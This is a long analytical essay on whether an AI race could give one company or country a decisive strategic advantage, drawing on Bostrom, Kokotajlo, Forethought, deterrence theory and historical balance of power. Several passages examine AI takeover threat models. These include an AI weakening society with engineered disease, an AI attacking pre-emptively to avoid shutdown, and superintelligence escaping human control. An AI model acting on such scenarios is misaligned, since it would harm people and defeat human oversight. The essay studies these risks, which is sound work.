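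Secrecy works best for discoveries that others would struggle to repeat. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to orchard robots that have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. A METR test described by The Decoder supports the comparison. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, averaging a little over 4 per cent a step. METR had six AI models continue from an advanced stage with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human researchers would have charged about $10,000 for a 4 per cent improvement.

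If Anthropic's agents mostly find easy improvements, a competitor's agents can probably find them too, and secrecy delays the competitor very little. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Those contributions still need human researchers, whom a competitor can hire.

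## When would a lead allow one actor to dominate?

A developer whose AI is 16 times as capable as its nearest rival's can sell better products, but to rule the world it would also have to overcome armies, governments and the rest of the economy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

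A decisive strategic advantage is a demanding standard. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that what is needed depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks. For example, the United States and Russia can each devastate the other with nuclear weapons but cannot rule it.

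Advocates of an AI race typically avoid Bostrom's term, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts "a decisive economic and military advantage" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of *Situational Awareness*. But a country with superior forces may still be unable to make a rival obey, so even a good argument that a lead would bring military superiority may not establish that the leader could dominate.

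### Having the advantage, knowing it and using it

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. People still disagree about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would only have given it a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. American leaders could not have found out who was right without starting the war.

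Even a leader who is sure of winning may decide not to attack. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's chapter, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as supporters of preventive war while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that the United States may have held back because the public would not have accepted the killing of millions of people when nobody could call it self-defence.

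The United States did not give up its monopoly either. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted and refused. According to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*, news of Soviet espionage also made it harder for Truman to argue at home for handing over the weapon in exchange for Stalin's promise not to build one. The monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

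Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI with a decisive advantage to be less restrained than a government, partly because it may be more willing to take risks. People rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling it would help. An AI might value every additional unit of resources equally. If such an AI controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources, it would accept a 10 per cent chance of getting everything and a 90 per cent chance of losing what it had, because on average it would end up with 10 per cent.

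Bostrom also thinks an AI would face less internal division. A movement that takes power with 60 per cent support may fear that one of its factions will turn on the others, whereas an AI could act as a single agent. Finally, a nuclear strike to secure dominance in the 1940s would have killed huge numbers of people, but a superintelligent AI might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone.

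The first two reasons assume an AI with open-ended goals whose many copies all cooperate, and today's systems may be poor guides to whether such an AI will exist. Easy, bloodless conquest would tempt human leaders too, so that reason doesn't need such an AI. A president who would never bomb 20 cities might agree to switch off a rival's missiles, so the American example is only weak evidence that a future leader would hold back.

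### How long a lead would be enough?

A small company would need an extraordinary gain in productivity to match the world's resources. In the discussion that Grace led, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of $1 billion. If AI made it 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought a decisive advantage was plausible mainly if change was fast and unexpected. For instance, if AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent.

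Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead could let one actor dominate even if AI progress is gradual. He starts from Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and then considers how much technological leads mattered in the past. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer ones would be limited only by their ammunition. He concludes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier.

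If progress becomes 10 times faster, 30 years of progress would take 3 years. If it becomes 100 times faster, they would take less than four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo argues that a leading AI project could keep its lead by hiding its own discoveries while using everything that others publish. He doesn't expect spying to speed up as much as progress, and investors already support AI companies for years without a profit. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

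If progress became 100 times faster, the four-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026 would equal about 33 years of progress at the old pace. If it became 10 times faster, the gap would equal just over three years. For a lead to allow one actor to dominate, the acceleration also has to reach weapons and factories. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled is about AI capabilities, and doesn't mean that a navy can get new ships twice as fast.

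The historical comparison is also too favourable to the side with better technology. The German army of 1939 could have beaten any army of 1910 in battle, but its tanks would soon have needed fuel and spare parts that the Europe of 1910 could not supply. In other cases, the losers' weaknesses mattered as much as the winners' weapons. Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but as *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts, he took advantage of a civil war and a population that disease had already weakened. Such conquests are still relevant to AI, since a capable AI could also look for divisions to exploit. But these examples show that we can't predict who would win from the number of years between two technologies.

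### The mistake Kokotajlo found

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a more basic problem, which he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so it is three years ahead. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the rivals discover 1,000 ideas a year and can catch up in less than four months. The project still has 300 ideas, or three years of progress at the old pace. According to his own historical argument, it needs 30 years' worth, or 3,000 ideas, to dominate.

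Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He then imagines that the leader makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. Public research is like a strong wind behind both cars that provides most of their acceleration, so the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

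He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and in a comment he described the corrected view as close to the opposite. On that view, the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for one project to gain a decisive advantage. But he did not rule out such an advantage. He still thought that faster progress shortens the lead needed for domination, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. If a single corporation did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough for it to gain a decisive advantage.

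The share of the leader's progress that comes from public research therefore matters a great deal. AI developers now keep more of their methods secret, so that share may be well below 90 per cent.

Kokotajlo also stressed that a company could control a country without defeating it. He imagined a corporation, probably one already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". A company that did this would get an army and a nuclear arsenal without building either. Its lead over other AI companies would then matter less than its ability to influence politicians and officials.

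### An advantage in one field

An AI could also be far ahead in one dangerous field without being ahead in everything. Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that what matters is whether an AI's ability to attack exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself. His example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and manufacturing. It weakens human society with diseases, then uses factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure.

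Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Small improvements in attack could then matter more than large improvements in general intelligence. But Schneier also says that society usually wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to bring it down. An AI could gain a decisive advantage this way only if a single success were catastrophic.

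An AI would also need to survive after taking control. If it depended on power stations run by people, it would gain little by killing the operators unless it could rebuild afterwards. Automation makes this easier over time. Sotala adds that an AI's values affect how capable it has to be. An AI whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi can use very destructive methods, but one that aims to make the people now alive happy must take control without harming many of them, which is harder.

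An AI that expects people to shut it down might attack before it is ready, even if it doubts that it can rebuild afterward, because waiting seems worse to it. So a threat to shut down a dangerous AI could deter it, or could prompt it to attack sooner, in an attack that would probably fail but still do terrible damage.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, simply by becoming much richer than all others combined. Suppose a country produces 25 per cent of the world's output, about the share of the United States, and AI raises its growth to 30 per cent a year. How soon it dominates the world economy depends on how fast everyone else grows. If the leader grows at rate g and the rest at rate h, its output relative to theirs rises by a factor of (1 + g)/(1 + h) each year. It starts with a third as much as the rest and needs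 nine times as much to reach 90 per cent, which is a 27-fold increase. The number of years is therefore

ln(27) / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)].

| Growth in the rest of the world | Years until the leader has 50% | Years until the leader has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 5 | 14 |
| 10% a year | 7 | 20 |
| 20% a year | 14 | 41 |
| 30% a year | Never | Never |

The leader would need a long head start to dominate. If other countries grew at 3 per cent for one year and then matched the leader's growth rate of 30 per cent, its share of world output would rise from 25 to only 30 per cent and stay there. A delay of five years would raise its share to 52 per cent, and a delay of ten years to 77 per cent. Followers in AI are months behind, so the leader could gain a head start of years only if other countries were much slower to build robots and factories than to copy models, or if it stopped them from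 building.

These figures assume that growth rates stay constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth keeps accelerating because AI and robots let a country turn output into more workers. In its simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ produces

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after t years. The growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so the larger one pulls away. Take two economies with outputs of 60 and 40, and set k at 0.001. At first they grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After 15 years, their outputs are 600 and 100, and the larger one's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. One year later it is 93 per cent.

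But countries that trade freely with one another grow more as one large economy would. If the United States has 25 per cent of world output and the countries with the other 75 per cent trade with one another, they will outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away from the rest. It thinks the United States could reach that share with a large enough lead in AI, and notes that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

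A country that stopped trading would have to replace what it used to import, such as ASML's chip-printing machines. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of the world's output would keep that share, so it might accept brief hardship for lasting dominance. It could also separate more gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

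Forethought regards the spread of technology as a much more serious obstacle. Its example is an American AI that tells German workers how to make robots with the machines they already have. Both sides profit greatly, but the robots are in Germany, where they can build more robots. If one American company refused such a contract, another would accept it. To keep the technology at home, the American government would have to block many profitable sales.

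In Forethought's account, competition between AI companies spreads power to other countries, and a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if somebody restrains those companies. This is a problem for the concentration reply. Forethought suggests that a small group might restrain them after a coup, or that the United States and its allies might extend their chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. In either case, the concentration would come from deliberate control at home as well as rivalry abroad.

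A company might avoid that problem, because it can decide for itself which sales to make. But it would first need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its machines, buildings and equipment. Forethought puts the capital in the rest of the world at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would pass that after nine doublings, when it would have $512 trillion. This would take nine months if its capital doubled every month. But Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period soon after human-level AI, which would give governments and competitors nine years to respond. Forethought considers the scenario unlikely but plausible, and more plausible if AI has gone far beyond human level before the company starts.

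A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have resources that no latecomer could match. Forethought is unsure whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. If each country got only a share in proportion to its economy, expanding into space would preserve an existing imbalance without making it worse.

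### Why nuclear weapons limit a leader's power

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and his colleague Nikita Lalwani argue that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not fully impose its will on a country with a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy compared the United States with Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, so the United States already produces 94 per cent of the two countries' combined output, but it still can't dictate to Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

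To remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, the leader could find and destroy all of those weapons, cut the communications between the rival's leaders and its nuclear forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. AI could help with each of these, for example by searching satellite images for mobile launchers, combining faint signals from thousands of underwater sensors to find submarines, or breaking into computer networks. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on communications is perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation.

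Here the attacker has to succeed every time. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so even a 1 per cent chance of missing a submarine is a serious risk. The chances of missing each one may not be independent, because a decoy that fools the attacker's sensors once may fool them every time. Several submarines could then escape together.

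An attacker can improve its odds by combining a first strike with missile defences. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of a rival's 500 warheads and the defences stop 90 per cent of the rest, two or three will get through on average, which could still mean the loss of two or three cities.

The attacker also cannot test its plan on the real target. A navy can practise on its own submarines, but these may sound different from the enemy's and use different decoys. To be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the navy would need about 3,000 successes in a row under realistic conditions. An AI could simulate far more attacks, but the simulations would include only the countermeasures that their designers knew or guessed. Testing malicious software on the enemy's network might reveal the software, and the enemy could then fix the weakness it exploits.

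Defenders also have cheap ways to create doubt. They can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers and play recordings of submarine noise underwater. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that a leading state would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons, trusting that none of these tricks had fooled it. A state might therefore be able to disarm its rival but never be certain enough to try. A state that wrongly believed it had this ability would be more dangerous.

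These obstacles matter less if AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. Rivals would see a country placing sensors throughout the oceans or building a vast missile shield, and would have time to respond. But if an AI suddenly became much better at analysing data that a country already collected, that country's rivals might not know their forces had become vulnerable. Lalwani and Winter-Levy warn that this could open dangerous windows of opportunity. Even then, they expect armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt a new system than its developer takes to build it.

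Nuclear deterrence also protects only some countries. Most have no nuclear weapons, and the leading actor might be able to coerce those that also lack a nuclear-armed ally, while leaving Russia and China alone. It would not be a singleton, but it could have enormous power over much of the world.

### The AI itself might hold the advantage

Even an AI that could disarm every rival would make its developer powerful only if the developer could control it. *Control Inversion* (2025), by Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people could not control a superintelligent AI. The paper defines control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre expects a superintelligent AI to "absorb" power instead of giving it to its owner. If that is right, being first to build one would determine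 only which developer released it.

In one of his illustrations, a chief executive experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her company, so her staff do almost a year's work in what feels to her like a week. Even if they are perfectly loyal, the company has moved on by the time she has read and answered one report. If she insisted on approving every important decision, the company would spend most of its time waiting for her. A competitor that let its AI decide would move much faster, so the race gives developers a reason to hand over control.

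Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 435* that people might survive the arrival of such systems but still disempower themselves. This could happen without a coup, with officials and executives keeping their titles while depending on decisions they no longer had time to understand.

If Aguirre is right, a race could still end in concentrated power, but the winning company or country would not hold that power. That undermines Aschenbrenner's hope that the free world will gain a decisive advantage by winning the race. In 2019, Kokotajlo likewise did not expect a human group to take over the world. He thought that an AI with the wrong goals might do so, but that a project that aligned its AI might choose not to, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

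Aguirre's argument applies best to AI that is far more capable than people. A weaker system with no plans of its own could still give its owner a military advantage just by finding mobile launchers in satellite images. Aguirre also accepts that people might be able to keep control of superintelligent AI if they built it from formally verified parts, whose behaviour they could prove mathematically, and increased its abilities slowly. Rivals would probably overtake a developer that did this during a race.

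## Would rivals catch up or stop the leader?

A leader can dominate only if its rivals neither catch up nor stop it. They might catch up by learning its methods, hiring its staff, stealing its models or training their own on its models' answers. If that failed, they could ally against the leader or sabotage its work. All of this takes time, and the faster AI improves, the less time they have.

Suppose rivals get everything the leader has after a fixed delay. The leader's advantage then depends on how many times capability doubles during that delay.

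| Delay before rivals have what the leader has | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every four months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4,096 times |

If the leader's advances take six months to leak, rivals stay within a factor of three of the leader at the slower pace of progress, but fall too far behind to catch up at the faster one. The channels that help rivals keep up today might therefore fail during an AI-driven acceleration, unless they sped up too.

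### Papers, people and stolen models

Rivals can read research as soon as it is published, so how long they wait for a leader's ideas depends on when it publishes them. A leader can also stop publishing, as most frontier developers did after ChatGPT came out. Its ideas then spread mainly through staff who leave for rivals. An engineer can change employers within weeks, and California, where several leading developers have offices, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. To limit what rivals learn this way, the leader can pay its staff to stay or divide the work so that each person knows only part of it.

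The leader can't easily avoid hiring people with ties to rival countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that an American government AI project would need Chinese nationals for a large fraction of its top researchers. They also describe how officials might pressure a researcher visiting home to reveal secrets before letting them leave. Fewer secrets will leak through staff if AI takes over the research, because AI agents don't resign and fewer people will understand the methods.

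Stealing the model's weights would then become more valuable, because the thief could immediately use the model to do AI research as well as use it as a product. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging app, is enough to spy on most AI companies. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies, so the leader would start to pull away again the next day. To keep up, the thief would have to steal each new model.

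Better security slows the leader's own work. If it made research 10 per cent slower, the leader would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year, and a four-month lead over a rival that kept its old pace would last a little over three years. That slowdown is reasonable if it prevents even one theft that would wipe out the lead at once, but a company that thinks theft is unlikely may still prefer speed.

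Distillation is slower than theft because a rival has to collect the leading model's answers and then train on them. It also works only while the leader lets outsiders use its model. The leader can close suspicious accounts, show less of the model's reasoning, or keep its best model to itself. That last option costs revenue, which a company may need to buy its next chips. A project funded by a government could do without that revenue, so rivals would find it harder to catch up.

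### What American chip controls achieved

A leader can also slow its rivals. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The lag formula used earlier for developers with different budgets gives a rough estimate of the effect of such controls. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, halving a follower's compute adds about three months to its lag, and cutting it to a tenth adds about 11 months. The lag grows further only if the follower's share of compute keeps shrinking.

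Results in 2025 and 2026 were mixed. American developers still made every frontier model, and Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months, which is consistent with the controls having had some effect. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with an estimated eleventh of the compute, a gap for which the formula would have predicted a lag of 10 to 12 months.

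That elevenfold gap in compute doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Moonshot is much poorer than OpenAI and would have bought fewer chips in a free market. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have owned without the controls, so nobody knows how many months the controls added to the US lead. The evidence does suggest that the controls have not given the United States a lead of several years. They may have had more effect on how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, which matters more if AI agents do the work of researchers or soldiers.

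Washington has not used its advantage consistently. In April 2025 it began to require Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 as well. Forethought's point that a leading country would have to block many profitable sales applies here, because Nvidia gains from sales that help the United States' main rival.

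Hendrycks and colleagues want stricter controls, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They propose licensing every sale of an advanced chip and sending inspectors to check where the chips are. A chip could also confirm its rough location by timing signals from several known places. They acknowledge that such features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

One of their suggestions goes much further: chips might stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic signature from an authorised body. Whoever issued the signatures could then switch off other people's AI, including that of a competitor who had broken no rule. Opponents of chip controls fear that the controls will concentrate power and lead to a single world government. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss the opponents' hands-off strategy as neither credible nor coherent. But the opponents have a point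 about this measure, unless several parties hold the keys and no single party can refuse a signature.

### Do the weak unite against the strong?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states to resist any power that threatened to dominate them by building up their own strength and forming alliances. Chatham House, a British research institute, sees signs of the first response in AI, as governments that fear depending on the United States or China try to build their own AI industries. Defence spending at levels last seen in the early Cold War could help pay for them. Chatham House expects smaller countries to have most success in spreading AI through their economies and finding uses for it. That might divide the market among more companies without helping anyone catch up with a leader in the most advanced AI.

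Rivals could narrow the gap further by forming an alliance. Suppose that ten countries each have 5 per cent of the leader's AI budget. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, each would be about 13 months behind on its own. If they pooled their budgets in one project, they would have half the leader's budget and be only three months behind. This would preserve a second centre of power, which pluralists want, but it would also merge ten developers into one, and each country would have to trust the others with the result.

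Europe's history gives reason to hope that such alliances will form, because for centuries every attempt to dominate the continent failed. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, asked whether other parts of the world show the same pattern. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) present the team's work at greater length in *The Balance of Power in World History*. They distinguish two claims that people often confuse: that states usually balance against a would-be dominant power, and that power is usually balanced as a result. Eight case studies test these claims in systems from Assyria and ancient India to the Americas before and after Columbus. The editors then use a larger dataset to count the decades that systems spent under one dominant power, two, or several.

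*What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) surveyed more than 40 state systems over 7,500 years and found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. Most systems moved towards dominance by a single power over time, but for that dominance to last, the power needed some legitimacy and shared institutions as well as strength, and it had to know when to stop expanding. Chinese emperors, for instance, mostly left Korea, Japan and Vietnam alone and accepted tribute from them.

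A count of decades doesn't give the odds that a new competition will end in domination. A system with 300 years of rivalry followed by 300 years of empire counts as balanced half the time, even though one power won, and a conquest that produced only a brief empire adds little to the count. The results still refute the idea that balance always returns. They are consistent with a weaker theory, that relative power strongly affects what states do but doesn't guarantee a balance. According to the blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, realists would struggle to give up this weaker theory.

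How balancing fails is more useful for thinking about AI than how often it fails. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both had many independent states that fought and formed alliances, but in China the state of Qin conquered all the others.

Qin was one of the weaker great powers until it began reforms in 356 BC. It drafted its people into the army, replaced noble officials with ones chosen by merit, and gave land to farmers whom it then taxed heavily. From 356 BC until its final victory, it started 51 wars involving great powers and won 47. Its victims' neighbours rarely helped, and alliances responded to only eight of the 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin but didn't stop its rise.

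The other states were busy fighting one another for land, and for decades Qin was not obviously the most dangerous state. Qin also worked to divide its rivals. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon his ally Qi, but handed over only six. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general drove Qin's army back. Qin then bribed officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted his king's throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. By then Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the six remaining states together were no longer a match for it.

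Hui thinks Europe escaped conquest by a single state because its would-be conquerors had particular weaknesses, not because states always unite against the strongest. French and Habsburg rulers hired mercenaries with borrowed money and sold public offices to pay their debts, so they could seldom hold what they conquered. Napoleon had a conscript army and nearly succeeded. But revolutionary France had alarmed its neighbours from the start, and Napoleon depended on allies, who supplied half of the 600,000 troops he sent against Russia in 1812, and Britain was rich enough to tempt those allies away.

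An AI developer could look as harmless as early Qin, because it sells useful services to the people it might later dominate. Its competitors may also profit from its success, as Google and Amazon profit from Anthropic's. A leader could similarly offer a country cheap access to its models in return for staying out of a rival project. If AI agents did most of the leader's work, it would need allies even less than Qin did.

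An AI leader's position would differ from Qin's in both timing and technology. Qin took 135 years to go from reform to empire, and each conquest gave it land and soldiers for the next. Its opponents had many chances to unite and wasted them. An AI leader might have only months, which would give its opponents less time to unite but also give the leader less time to divide them. Unlike the states Qin defeated, rival states today could copy the leader's technology by stealing a file, and some could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

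### A four-year monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the best-known case of a huge technological lead that did not result in world rule. This was partly because of American restraint and partly because the monopoly ended before the United States had a large arsenal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two, though they still had to find uranium and build reactors themselves.

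Theft could work faster in AI than it did with nuclear weapons, since a stolen model runs as soon as the thief has enough chips. But AI can also help build better AI, while a bomb doesn't help design the next one. If AI does more and more of the research, a lead as long as the four-year nuclear monopoly would therefore be far more dangerous. If capability doubled every four months, such a lead would make the leader 4,096 times as capable as its rival. America's recent AI leads over China have been much shorter than four years.

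The United States did not use force to stop its rivals from getting nuclear weapons. It considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments have been much more willing to attack a weak country's project than a strong country's.

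### Could sabotage stop a breakthrough?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect major powers to stop one another. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other. If one state seemed about to build a vastly superior AI, its rivals would fear domination if it kept control of the system and disaster if it lost control, so they would have reason to disable the project before it was finished. A state that expected this would not try for a monopoly. They say that MAIM already exists and that governments should take care to preserve it.

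The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or bribed employees could then spoil training data, damage the weights or make chips fail more often. The victim might not notice, because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The computer worm Stuxnet, aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, is an example of covert sabotage. Analysts think it destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued.

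The leader's obvious defence against sabotage is to put its computers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A country that is only months ahead would lose its lead if it spent extra years digging. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, and insiders could still betray it afterwards. This is a good argument against building underground, but the leader has other options. It could spread its work over many sites, or use its superior AI to find flaws in its own networks and attack its rivals' computers, in which case sabotage could favour the leader.

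*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising, partly because mutual threats slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does. But it finds it implausible that deterrence could halt AI permanently, and warns that threats of sabotage could lead to war. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, it argues, only the threat of missiles would remain, and each side would have to choose between starting a war and letting the other win.

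This is awkward because Hendrycks and colleagues also want better security, so that terrorists can't steal dangerous models. Developers would have to keep criminals out while leaving foreign intelligence services able to get in. A level of security that does both may exist, since major states have far better hackers than terrorists do, but it would be hard to maintain on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments could agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

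Detecting that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage is a harder problem. Satellite images can show a data centre being built, and its electricity use gives some idea of its activity, but a better training method leaves no such trace. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress there had sped up. A foreign spy would have to judge whether the next model will bring a decisive advantage, which is less certain still.

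False alarms would be common. Suppose that one in 100 of the projects a state watches is close to a breakthrough, and that its spies flag 90 per cent of those projects but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged projects would then be close to a breakthrough. Attacking after every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects, though a state that waited for proof might act too late. Many data centres also serve ordinary customers, so a mistaken attack would do more harm.

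Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce such errors, possibly by AI systems that check a site's code and report only whether it breaks the agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. If it worked, states would need to rely less on spies, and the arrangement would start to resemble an arms-control agreement backed by threats.

Even if rivals correctly detect a breakthrough, they have to do so early enough to stop the leader. If they needed two months to notice it and two more to decide on an attack and carry it out, an AI that doubled in capability every month would be 16 times as capable by then. The leader might also have copied the finished model to other sites, so destroying one data centre would no longer eliminate it. If the AI's capability doubled every four months instead, it would be only twice as capable, and sabotage could still set the leader back. MAIM is therefore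 more credible against a slow, visible build-up that depends on a few huge data centres than against a sudden improvement in software.

It also protects states from one another but doesn't protect people from their own government or a company at home. A competing developer in the same country can't lawfully hack the leader's training run, and a foreign power has no reason to intervene to protect that country's voters.

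## Can power concentrate while several rivals remain?

A country that no foreign power can dominate may still fall under the control of a few of its own people. People who think the AI race will concentrate power can therefore argue that several firms or states may keep competing while most people lose influence over all of them. This is a weaker claim than that the race will produce a singleton, a single actor in control of the world.

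Power can concentrate within companies without changing the usual measures of competition. Suppose ten AI companies have equal sales, which gives a low concentration index of 1,000. If each company has 100,000 employees, its directors cannot do much that the staff refuse to do. If AI then replaces the staff, the directors need only each other's agreement. The index stays the same because it depends only on the companies' shares of sales.

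| Market | Concentration index | People whose cooperation the companies need |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal companies, each with 100,000 staff | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Ten equal companies, each with five directors and no staff | 1,000 | 50 |
| One cooperative whose million members do its work and elect its board | 10,000 | 1 million |

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly but are still "immensely powerful". In their 2045 scenario, four companies have together automated about 6 per cent of the world economy. Each takes in around 15 times as much as Walmart or Amazon does today, but keeps only 1 per cent of that revenue, or $100 billion a year. Investors earn poor returns, most of the gains go to other people and businesses, and wealth may become more equal.

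Goldstein and Salib don't explain what the companies' power would consist of. It can't be the power to overcharge, since any of the four that tried would lose its customers to the others. But competition restrains a company only in choices that customers notice and rivals don't copy. If all four companies refused the same kinds of request, or sold the same surveillance tools to the police, customers would have nowhere else to go. The four would also share political interests, such as low taxes on AI. If each spent a tenth of its profit on lobbying, together they would spend $40 billion a year.

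### Why governments need their people

Governments can tax and regulate companies, so a public that controls its government still has some control over AI firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken the public's influence over both governments and companies. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But governments and companies also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content even when nobody is protesting. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

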